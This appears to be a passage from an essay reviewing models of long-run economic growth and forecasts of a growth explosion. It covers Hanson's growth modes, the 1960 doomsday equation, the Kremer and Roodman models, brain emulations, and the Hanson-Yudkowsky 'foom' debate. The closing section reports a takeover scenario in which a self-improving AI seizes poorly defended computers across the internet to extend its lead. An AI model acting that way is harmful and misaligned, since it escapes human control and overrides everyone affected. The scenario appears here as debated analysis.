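| 1970–1980 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
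| 1980–1990 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 2000–2019 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

Growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed, while the CES model has it rising throughout. The slowdown was already visible in De Long's figures when Hanson wrote, but he could fairly have treated it as one of the fluctuations his model ignores, since it had lasted only 30 years and he was fitting two million years of data. It has now lasted more than 50 years. The sum of four exponentials also misses the boom and the slowdown, but its growth rate levels off near 4.6 per cent and so stays close to actual growth since then.

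Neither model could have shown a lasting slowdown. When exponentials are added, or combined with a positive power as Hanson did, the faster term always gains on the slower one, so the overall growth rate can only rise. Hanson's general formula allows a slower mode to take over if the power is negative, but he never needed a negative power to fit the data. Every transition in his tables is therefore a speed-up partly because of the formula he used.

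The record since 2000 counts against the 6.3-year doubling time, and so against the forecast Hanson calculated from it, that the next doubling time would be one to two weeks. It provides little evidence about whether another jump will come. It is also consistent with the existence of growth modes, because the simpler model, with a steady 15-year doubling time, has done reasonably well. Under that model, the next doubling time would be between three weeks and four years, and the earliest sample date that has not yet passed is 2032.

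### Two or three past cases

Hanson's forecast treats each speed-up in growth as a random draw from a fixed distribution, but he has only three draws. Two are transitions in the human economy, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The third comes from comparing the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human population, and one can reasonably object that these are different kinds of thing.

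That third case greatly narrows the estimate of the next doubling time. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the 6.3 years is exactly right, standard statistics gives a 90 per cent range of about 5 days to 5 weeks with all three cases, but about 16 hours to more than seven months with only the two human ones. Both ranges assume that there will be another speed-up. If a slowdown had been just as likely as a speed-up each time, three speed-ups in a row would still happen one time in eight.

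The number of cases also changed while Hanson was working on the paper. The draft that Finney discussed in March 2000 used older estimates of prehistoric population, and its CES table had two hunting modes, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. The second was only about 10 times as fast as the first. If the next jump were like that one, the economy would double about every seven months. By May, Hanson had replaced the old estimates with two new ones, and the extra mode had disappeared, along with its tenfold speed-up. He had good reasons for the change, since the new figures came from genetic evidence and the old ones from forty-year-old speculation. But the pattern of "over one hundred times faster" appeared only after he changed a few Stone Age figures, so it isn't very firm.

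A reader of Hanson's blog complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because almost everyone who heard it will die before they can check it. Hanson's prediction of how fast the economy will grow is more specific than his prediction of when the change will come. If growth jumped to 10 per cent a year and stayed there, the world economy would double every seven years, and the new growth mode he predicted would have arrived without anything that makes it a singularity.

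Hanson was more careful than people who quote him tend to be. In the March draft he called his data "questionable" and his model "vastly oversimplified". The abstract of the May version makes the forecast depend on two conditions, that a faster mode is possible and that modes resemble one another. In the body of that paper he was bolder, writing that anyone who accepts those conditions will find it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a very dramatic change is likely within a century. In the December 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear. The 2008 article opens with Hanson saying he expects a change more dramatic than the last two. He wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that in the last draft he sent the magazine he had said only that such a change "may" come and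 might be "just as dramatic".

Hanson's main defence was that the earlier jumps in growth would have sounded equally absurd beforehand. A hunter would have had no reason to believe that the human population would soon grow 250 times as fast. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects the forecast only because it sounds ridiculous, but it does not help distinguish true forecasts from false ones, since most absurd-sounding predictions turn out to be wrong.

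### Why very fast growth could not last

Hanson called it "quite unreasonable" to expect an endless series of faster growth modes leading to infinite output, because fast growth would soon reach physical limits. He asked only whether there might be one more mode.

Hanson illustrated this with a growth mode far slower than the one he forecast. If the economy doubled every two years for 20 doublings, which is more doublings than any mode has had so far, it would become about a million times larger in 40 years. He was not sure how many faster modes could follow before the economy reached fundamental limits, but he thought it very likely that it would reach them within a few decades at most.

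If world product doubled every two weeks, it would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁰ in 266 doublings, or a little over ten years. At the present doubling time of about 15 years, the same growth would take about 4,000 years. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Better designs can raise economic value without using more matter, but it is hard to imagine them making each atom as valuable as today's entire world economy.

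## Models in which growth accelerates towards infinity

Hanson divided history into a few eras of steady growth. Other researchers interpret much the same record as one long acceleration, in which growth speeds up as the world's population or output rises. Their curves are hyperbolic, so they reach infinity on a date that can be calculated. The most famous such date was Friday 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

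Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their numbers level off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that human populations might instead grow faster as they get larger, because people can communicate and form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole species acts as a single player in a game against nature, and more people would make the coalition stronger.

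The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They got

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is world population and τ is the number of years left until late 2026 (2026.87, to be exact). The power is so close to 1 that the growth rate is almost proportional to population, which is the case k = 2 in the equation dx/dt = x^k. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent.

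The authors gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way and were partly joking when they named a day. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The authors also extended the curve backwards, which gave a human population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

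In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. The table repeats the calculation for later years.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | 37 billion | 8 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

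When the day came, Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, congratulated his readers on surviving it. About 8.3 billion people were alive.

Demographers had attacked the forecast from the start. In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote that events would show it to be unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). He was wrong, because the population was slightly ahead of the curve for more than thirty years. Nautilus reports that the economist Javier Birchenall, in an essay in Science, found the hyperbola more accurate than the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low.

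SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says that population began to fall behind the formula's prediction around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says it was still ahead in 1994. The disagreement is small, because the formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, very close to the true figure.

The growth rate diverged from the formula much earlier than total population did. The formula gives a growth rate of 99/τ per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2 per cent in 1977 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen by half, according to Open Philanthropy. Population stayed close to the curve into the 1990s only because it had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s. Someone tracking the growth rate instead of the total could have seen the forecast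 failing by the late 1970s.

Population left the curve because families had fewer children. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains that the earlier boom happened because sanitation, better food and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive, not because families grew larger. That source of growth runs out because death rates can fall only so far. Parents also tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Education, paid work for women and contraception lowered birth rates further.

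"Doomsday" calculated that halving the 1960 birth rate would hold the population steady, and proposed a "peoplo-stat" to do it. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then. India and China used coercion, but birth rates also fell almost everywhere else. Population still grows a little, because people live longer than they did in 1960.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues never explained in detail how coalitions would speed up growth. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a definite mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two assumptions:

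- Everyone can share an idea. Two farmers can't use the same plough at once, but every farmer can use the idea of a plough. If each person is equally likely to think of something useful, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and all of them benefit from each one.
- Technology limits population. This comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who thought that people with more food would have more children until they were as poor as before. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer ones.

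In the simplest version, with A for the level of technology, N for population, and c and g for constants, the two assumptions become

N = cA and dA/dt = gNA, so dN/dt = gN²

This is again the case k = 2, so Kremer's mechanism would produce roughly the Doomsday curve. But Kremer did not forecast an infinite population. As Hanson noted, he added a correction for the recent slowdown. The mechanism works only if people turn extra output into extra children, which they have largely stopped doing.

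Kremer also had evidence from societies that could not share ideas with each other. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas from Eurasia, and Tasmania from Australia. If population drives invention, the regions that started with more people should have moved ahead, and by the time European ships arrived, Eurasia did have the most advanced technology and Tasmania some of the simplest. This is better evidence than a curve through world totals, because it compares separate societies over the same period. But there are only a few cases, and the larger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

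Kremer's main claim was that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population through most of history. This can be checked against his own population figures, which Equitable Growth and *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) reproduce. If the rule were exact, every entry in the last column below would be the same.

| Period | Typical population | Growth per year | Growth per year for each 100 million people |
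|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4.5 million | 0.004% | 0.10% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 16 million | 0.058% | 0.36% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 92 million | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| AD 1–1000 | 210 million | 0.044% | 0.02% |
| 1000–1500 | 340 million | 0.094% | 0.03% |
| 1500–1750 | 550 million | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| 1750–1850 | 930 million | 0.51% | 0.05% |
| 1850–1950 | 1.7 billion | 0.73% | 0.04% |

The rule fits fairly well after AD 1, when the last column varies by a factor of less than three while population grows about 15-fold. Before then it fails badly. Growth per 100 million people was about 17 times as high between 5000 and 1000 BC as in the first millennium AD. In that millennium growth fell by almost two-thirds, although there were far more people to have ideas.

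"Doomsday" starts its data just after a period that fits its model poorly. It claims that Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, would have predicted the date it gives for infinite population to within 300 years. Birchenall gives a less favourable example in Nautilus. An observer in 200 BC who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected the world to reach its present population by about the year 1000.

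### Roodman's model of world product

Once people started to take the benefits of growth as income instead of children, population became a poor measure of how much the world could produce or invent. David Roodman therefore used world product in his 2020 study for Open Philanthropy. He started his data in 10,000 BC because older figures are even more speculative, and because he thought ideas spread differently before people had language.

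Roodman's equation makes the growth rate proportional to a power of world product:

growth rate = s × (world product)^B

Here B equals k − 1 in the equation dx/dt = x^k, so the smooth curve reaches infinity at a finite date whenever B is above zero. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which means each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. Under Kremer's rule, B is 1, and each doubling of population doubles the growth rate.

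Roodman then added a random term. In his model, a shock has lasting effects. A plague that cuts output also slows later growth, because growth depends on output. Researchers who fit a smooth curve usually treat each departure from it as a one-off error that doesn't affect what follows. Roodman borrowed the mathematics for his model from finance, where economists had used it to price stock options.

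The random term let Roodman generate alternative histories. In one of his first twenty runs from 10,000 BC, the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000. He also ran 10,000 histories, and the real one stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles.

Starting from actual world product in 2019, half of the simulated histories reached infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable. Instead, the estimated probability that growth would never explode was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That estimate assumes that the equation continues to hold, and the chance that it won't is far greater than 1 in 10⁶⁹.

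The random term was most useful for measuring how badly Roodman's model failed. He fitted the model only to data before a given date, simulated the next step many times and checked where the real figure fell. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. If the model were right, three in a row that high would happen about one time in 1,000. The four figures since 1990 were all low. Roodman concluded that the nineteenth century had broken with the past and that recent growth had been slower and steadier than his model implied.

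World product has fallen further behind Roodman's curve since 2019. The smooth version of the curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, in 1990 prices, which would require average growth of about 11 per cent a year from $73.6 trillion in 2019. At that rate, world product would be about $130 trillion by 2026, whereas growth of 3 per cent a year gives about $90 trillion. A late burst of growth could still return the economy to the curve.

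Besides the fit, Roodman drew on standard growth theory, which is associated with the economist Robert Solow and treats an economy as a giant factory that turns labour, capital and technology into output. Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, which is why growth in his model settles at a steady rate. Roodman let people invest output in technology too. In his simple example, suppose the economy starts with one unit of everything and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input, including technology, rises by the amount of output. Doubling the other inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again.

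| Generation | Each input | Output | Growth over previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 times |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 9 times |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 49 times |

Roodman found that such an economy can explode even if ideas get harder to find, as long as investment in finding them grows fast enough. This result makes acceleration look less like an accident of curve-fitting, but the model assumes that more output brings more workers. That was true for most of history but no longer is in most rich countries. Today the feedback would have to work mainly through spending on research and machines.

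### How much the early figures can show

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether anyone could tell Roodman's smooth acceleration from a history with one or two jumps. He pointed out that the early population figures are guesses for most of the world. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. When he fitted a curve to population figures up to 1700, the data were consistent with any value of B from about −0.2 to 0.5, including zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth. He didn't put much weight on this result either, because it came from the same poor figures.

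Garfinkel also had historical reasons to think growth came in jumps. Hunters could accumulate little wealth because they had to carry whatever they owned. Farmers could clear land and breed better animals, and industrial societies had fossil fuels and organised research, so growth may have worked differently in each kind of economy. Radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use as a rough guide to past population, suggest that growth surged at different times in different regions as intensive farming began, though some archaeologists distrust this method. Part of the growth after 1500 came from maize and potatoes brought from the Americas, which could happen only once. Garfinkel thought jumps were about as plausible as continuous acceleration.

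Estimates of world product can't settle the matter, because nobody measured it before modern times. De Long, whose series Hanson used, had to infer incomes before 1820 from population growth. Any speed-up in population growth therefore counts twice in De Long's series, as more people and as higher incomes.

The population figures also share a source. Hanson (2000) says that De Long followed Kremer in using Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* for the period since 10,000 BC. If Kremer's and Hanson's models both fit well, that is partly because they were fitted to many of the same guesses. De Long warns in the Equitable Growth reprint that agreement between population historians does not show that they are right.

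Roodman accepted a good deal of this. He thought that growth might well accelerate in episodes, and his own test had pointed that way. But he made three replies:

- Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, Kremer's rule. Any B above zero still leads to infinity, and Roodman's own estimate was about half of Kremer's value.
- A curve always fits if its author can call every miss an error. To compare two accounts of history, one has to say how large the errors should be and whether one error makes the next more likely.
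- Separate eras do not rule out a singularity. If each era is a hundred times as fast as the last, as in Hanson's model, the one after next could begin within days of the next one.

The last reply goes further than Hanson did, since he expected physical limits to end the series.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the exchange, had a simpler argument for acceleration. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1. In Kremer's series it grew only about 42-fold, and no one thinks the early figures are wrong by nearly enough to explain the difference. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point.

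This is convincing, but it does not show that the speed-up was gradual. In Kremer's figures, nearly all of the shortfall comes from the years before 5000 BC. Population then grew by an average of 0.07 per cent a year until AD 1 and 0.06 per cent from AD 1 to 1500. The growth rate rose and fell within those 6,500 years but had no upward trend. That looks more like Hanson's farming era, with its steady 0.08 per cent, than like a hyperbola. However, Hanson used most of the same estimates, so the match is not independent support for him.

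In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that the past fits acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously, and that he was far from confident in that reading. If better data ruled out smooth acceleration, he would fall back on Hanson's eras, which also point to a dramatic speed-up within about a century. He thought his case for taking explosive growth seriously would then be somewhat weaker but still sound. On either reading, growth has not always been as steady as it was in the twentieth century, so past steadiness is a poor reason to dismiss explosive growth.

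The dispute matters more for timing than Karnofsky suggests. If growth has always accelerated, an explosion will occur if the trend continues, and forecasters can estimate its date from thousands of years of data. If history consists of jumps, they have to assume there will be another and guess its date from two or three examples. Karnofsky concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the jumps to follow a pattern.

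### What a fair comparison would need

Hanson had compared the two kinds of curve himself and found that exponentials fitted much better than a hyperbola. The comparison was uneven, because his sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable numbers, a size and a doubling time for each exponential, while a hyperbola has at most three. He also used figures back to two million BC, a period Roodman left out.

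The extra numbers alone would not explain so large a difference if the 54 errors were independent, but the errors are related. Hanson said his model mainly missed fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so errors in neighbouring estimates tend to be in the same direction. The 54 estimates therefore provide far less evidence than 54 independent ones would.

A fair test would use the same figures, from the same starting date, for both models. Each model would need a random term like Roodman's, so that a researcher could calculate the probability of each new figure given the earlier ones. The researcher would fit both models to the early data, score them on the later data, and allow for possible large errors in the early population figures. In 2020 Roodman was still looking for a good way to build randomness into a model with sudden accelerations.

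The evidence so far doesn't clearly favor either side. Someone who fitted exponentials to data up to 1700 would have seen almost no sign of industry and would probably have missed the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's model at least gave about a one-in-twenty chance of output as high as it was in 1820. But a steady exponential fits the period since 1990 better than a hyperbola does.

### What infinity means in these formulas

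No version of the test could make the infinity itself believable, and a hyperbolic formula can fail long before its singular date, as the doomsday equation did. Even in countries with very large families, there are seldom more than about 50 births a year for every 1,000 people, so a population can hardly grow faster than 5 per cent a year even if nobody dies. The growth rate given by the equation passed 5 per cent in 2007, nineteen years before its singular date. Actual growth had already fallen below the curve in the 1970s.

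World product has no such simple limit, but Roodman pointed out that innovation in his equation is a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly, while real inventions come in steps and take time to spread. In his simple economy with one step per generation, output becomes enormous but never infinite. He also tried a version in which production uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them. Output shot up as before and then collapsed.

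Roodman therefore took the infinity as a sign of instability and did not expect the economy to reach it. He quoted the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". He thought another economic explosion was likely if the long-run pattern continued, but that a collapse or a mixture of the two was also possible.

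Even this reading may be too strong, since a change of regime need not be dramatic. When population left the doomsday curve, the new regime was smaller families, which could not have been predicted from the equation.

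## Hanson on what would cause the next speed-up

Past totals may suggest that growth will speed up again, but they can't show why, and Hanson looked for a cause in separate work. In June 1998 he set out what a technology would have to do to make the world economy grow much faster, and doubted that any single technology could do it. By September he had a candidate in machines able to replace human workers. He later argued that the first such machines would probably be whole brain emulations, computer copies of particular people's brains.

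### Why most inventions leave growth unchanged

In the June paper, Hanson treated growth as a question of investment. He used "capital" to mean anything that helps make what people want, including their skills. People can use capital to make goods or to make more capital. Technology determines which investments are possible, and patience determines how much people save, because they give something up today only if it brings them enough later.

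If the world's possible projects were lined up from most to least profitable, investors would fund them in order until the next project would return less than they demand. The last project they funded would set the market rate of return.

A technology that makes the best projects far more profitable may still leave growth unchanged, because hardly anyone owns a long-term right to a project. If a new kind of car becomes a slightly better investment every year, an investor who waits for a very high return will lose the chance to a rival. Someone will start as soon as the return is ordinary, so competition to start first uses up the extra profit. Hanson's example was Microsoft, whose dominance of PC operating systems gave it very attractive investments, but only after an open contest in which competitors had tried harder because the prize was so large.

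To speed up growth, a technology must raise the return on the worst project anyone funds, which means improving nearly every kind of capital. Bottlenecks make this difficult. Even if electricity cost almost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay for delivery, which Hanson thought made up most of the price. Computer prices were falling very fast, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them was not. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

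With Hanson's standard value for how much people dislike risk, his equations reduce to one formula for the growth of the world economy:

growth rate = (p − n) × x / (1 − x), where x = s/i

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3 per cent a year, and n is population growth, 1.4 per cent when he wrote. The share of capital that goes into making more capital is s, and the share of a project's return that its investors keep is i. (Hanson printed this as the formula for growth per person, but his equations yield total growth.)

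| Savings ratio x | World growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 43 years |
| 68% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 3.4% | 20 years |
| 80% | 6.4% | 11 years |
| 90% | 14% | 5 years |
| 95% | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 99% | 158% | 5 months |

At the top of the table, the economy is in what Hanson called the slow growth mode. Better technology mainly leads people to save more, and growth rises gradually. Near the bottom, the economy is in the fast mode, where people can hardly save more than they already do, so further improvements go almost entirely into higher returns and faster growth.

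Reaching the fast mode requires i to be below 1, because people cannot save more than their entire income. An i below 1 means that investment, on balance, benefits people who did not invest, as when a company's invention helps firms that copy it. The worst project that investors fund must also bring an enormous return.

Hanson estimated that x had risen from 13 per cent in 1750 to 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. If it kept rising at that pace, it would approach 100 per cent around 2150. He warned that the growth estimate for 1750 was very crude, and he had no good estimate of i. The trend has also stopped, as the same formula gives an x of 62 per cent for 2024, based on the IMF's growth figure of 3.3 per cent and population growth of about 1 per cent. The fall since 1995 is mainly due to slower population growth.

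Hanson therefore answered the question in the paper's title with "probably not", at least for any single invention. He wrote that anyone who disagreed should explain in standard economic terms why their favourite technology would meet the conditions.

### When machines can do human jobs

Hanson soon took up the challenge himself. On 30 September 1998, he announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998) that he had "finally" done a formal analysis of machines that could do people's work. Labour goes into almost every project, so cheaper labour could raise returns almost everywhere.

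In the revised paper, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, distinguished two effects of machines on workers. A machine complements workers when it makes their own tasks more valuable, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant. It substitutes for them when it does the task instead. Economists had mostly seen the first effect, and many expected it to continue. Hanson wanted a model that could produce both:

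Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Y is world product, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers, and K all other capital. The powers determine how much each input affects output, so 10 per cent more labour raises it by roughly 2.5 per cent. They add up to 0.77, so doubling labour, computers and other capital together raises output by only about 70 per cent.

L is the number of human workers plus the number of machines that can do human jobs. While such machines cost more than they would earn, nobody builds any. Ordinary computers go on complementing people, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines become cheap enough, investors build them for as long as they pay. The growth rate changes as follows:

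- Before: growth = (a + 0.25h + 0.02c) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)
- After: growth = (a + 0.27c) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

Hanson assumed that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and that computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 35 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year before the speed-up, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 per cent a year after it, doubling every 18 months.

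The top of the fraction grows about fivefold, because the cost of labour now falls as fast as the price of computers. The bottom shrinks by half, because investors can now use output to make more workers as well as more buildings and equipment.

| Assumption | Doubling time after the change |
|---|---|
| Hanson's main case | 18 months |
| Some jobs still go only to humans | 27 months |
| Powers of all three inputs 20 per cent higher | under 6 months |
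| Computer prices halve every three years | 26 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 16 years |

Hanson calculated the first three rows, and the last two follow from his formula. Nearly all of the speed-up in this model comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, an economy full of machine workers would grow no faster than ours does in his example. Being able to manufacture workers is not enough to speed up growth in this model, because each extra round of investment yields less than the one before.

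He considered his estimates conservative because he assumed that technology would improve no faster in a faster economy. He also tried a version in which people learn by doing, so that more production brings better technology. In that version, machines taking over less than 4 per cent of labour's role was enough to cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. If they took over very slightly more, growth accelerated without limit. A result so sensitive to one number isn't much use for forecasting, and Hanson kept to the simpler version so that readers would not blame his conclusions on a peculiar model. But he also assumed that new capital is ready for use at once and never wears out, which exaggerates growth.

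In a further version, machines take over jobs one by one, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage, but the change could still be quick. If jobs are ranked by the size of that advantage, it might be three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. In that case, if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three-quarters in four years.

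Wages in these models rise for a long time and then collapse. Once machines can do a job, competition pushes its pay down to the cost of using a machine, which halves every two years. A salary of $40,000 would fall to $1,250 within a decade. The number of machine workers would double about every ten months, faster than the economy, so output per worker would shrink. People could still become very rich, but only by owning capital. If they kept a fixed share of all capital, their income would double every 18 months along with the economy.

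Hanson offered his history of growth as independent support for his model. An early version of that history gave a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years from around 2025, close to what the model implied. By 2000 he had changed the historical forecast to a doubling time of weeks, so the two no longer agreed. The year 2025 has now passed without any such speed-up.

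### The rising sea

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson presented the argument without equations. He ruled out most innovations as the cause of an economy-wide speed-up because each affects too little of the economy. In rich countries, energy, farming, transport and construction are each a small part of it. Even nanotechnology advanced enough to make factories extremely cheap would reduce only the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10 per cent of American output. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, and Hanson argued that much of the rest pays for labour indirectly, since company profits often reward the earlier work of founders. He considered human time and attention the only resources that are always in short supply.

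He then compared the world's tasks to a landscape in which higher ground represents tasks where people have a greater advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are among the peaks. Machines do the tasks that are under water, and the sea rises as machines become cheaper or more capable. People lose the tasks that flood, but the tasks still above water become more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars, machines did most of the assembly. Designers and machinists earned more because so much money depended on their work, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less.

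So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. Hanson thought this could change if the water reached a wide plateau, a great many tasks at which people have about the same advantage. One more small rise would then flood most of them. He gave three reasons why growth would take off:

- Factories can make machine workers far faster than people can raise and educate children. He thought this alone could double or quadruple growth rates.
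- The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of labour would start to fall with it.
- A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them, so they would improve faster than before.

None of these reasons relies on Good's intelligence explosion. Even after labour became cheap, land, raw materials and official permits would still be scarce, so some of the bottlenecks in Hanson's June 1998 paper would remain.

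### Why he chose brain emulations

The plateau is one reason emulations suited Hanson's argument. An emulation would be about as good as a person at most tasks, so the first affordable ones could take over a huge range of jobs at nearly the same time.

He also had a practical reason. He doubted that researchers would understand the mind well enough to design one within a century, but thought they might be able to copy one without understanding it. That would take a fast enough computer, a scan detailed enough to show every connection in the brain, and a model of how each type of neuron part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. He expected the first two within a few decades and thought the neuron models might take longer. He was encouraged by Blue Brain, a project at IBM and a Swiss institute that by 2006 had modelled about 10,000 neurons from a rat, though a human brain has about 86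 billion.

Kling (2008), an economist who had argued the point with Hanson in person, thought emulation was impossible because a brain depends on its body's experience. He wrote that an emulator that had never lived in his body while he learned to catch a baseball could not direct that body to catch one. But the brain that Hanson's engineers would scan has already learned to catch, and a good enough copy would include whatever the learning had changed. Kling's objection is stronger against a mind that engineers build from scratch, though one of his readers pointed out that a mind that could learn to run his body within a year or two would be impressive enough.

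Hanson's economic argument depends on copies being cheap. He supposed that the first emulation might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less. Employers would train a few emulations intensively and then copy the best. Investors would scan only the people most likely to make flexible and cooperative workers, so trillions of workers might be copied from a few people. Some might have bodies a few millimetres tall, live billions to a skyscraper, and earn wages that barely covered rent, power and spare parts.

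Most people could not live on such wages and would depend on property. Owners of land, or of businesses that make and maintain machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 that kept pace would become about $41 million in a year. Hanson concluded that a small part of the total wealth would let everyone live in comfort. The arithmetic is right, but anyone who owned nothing when wages collapsed would have no share to grow and would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

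His book *The Age of Em* (2016) used standard results from economics and other fields to describe this world in far more detail than the 2008 article. Most "ems" in it are copies of fewer than a thousand people and organise themselves into clans. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and some copies exist only to do a few hours' work. The economy doubles every month or so, and the whole era may last only a year or two before something else replaces it, though a typical em would experience that as more than a thousand years. Because the book is so specific, it makes many more claims that could be wrong. The whole book assumes that emulations arrive before any other machine that can replace most workers.

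### One system or a whole economy

In November 2008 Hanson began a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both expected machines to bring change much faster than any in history. Hanson thought that many firms and countries would speed up together, trading with each other. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else, which people in the debate called going "foom". If he was right, the future would depend on that system's goals.

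*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another and plans to keep the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He wrote that sets of tools sometimes improve one another in a rapid burst, but that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

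Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed an audience hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse most of them had seen. He understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved the project, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

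Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not done enough to improve the people who were building them. A better text editor may help an engineer write a still better one, but it doesn't change the engineer's brain. He asked how Engelbart's case differed from two earlier ones in which a world takeover did succeed, evidently meaning the first living things and the human brain. He thought farming "sets too low a standard" for what a self-improving mind might do. Such an AI could also seize poorly defended computers across the internet and defend them against rival AIs, which would help it extend an early lead.

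Hanson accepted that some innovations had produced a single winner. All life on Earth seems to descend from one form, and no trace of any competitor remains. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. Firms copy each other's products, follow common standards and buy from the same suppliers, who gain when their customers do. He saw no reason why an AI should build a lead more easily than a team of people with good tools. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects might differ so much in design that one could not use another's improvements, and that people who thought they were racing for an all-or-nothing prize would be less willing to share them.

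These examples reflect a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Hanson compares it to a workshop full of specialised tools. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks most of the value lies in the more specific tools, and that human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a clearly different design. If he is right, no project can get far ahead of the others through a single discovery. But the human example can also support Yudkowsky, because if a few modest improvements let one species of ape dominate the planet, a few modest improvements to an AI might also have very large effects.

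Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how far the past can guide predictions. Hanson trusted patterns that had held across several eras, and distrusted theories that treated the next change as an exception. Yudkowsky thought machines able to redesign their own minds justified an exception. Hanson's patterns rested on very few past cases, and there were no past cases of the kind of change Yudkowsky was predicting.

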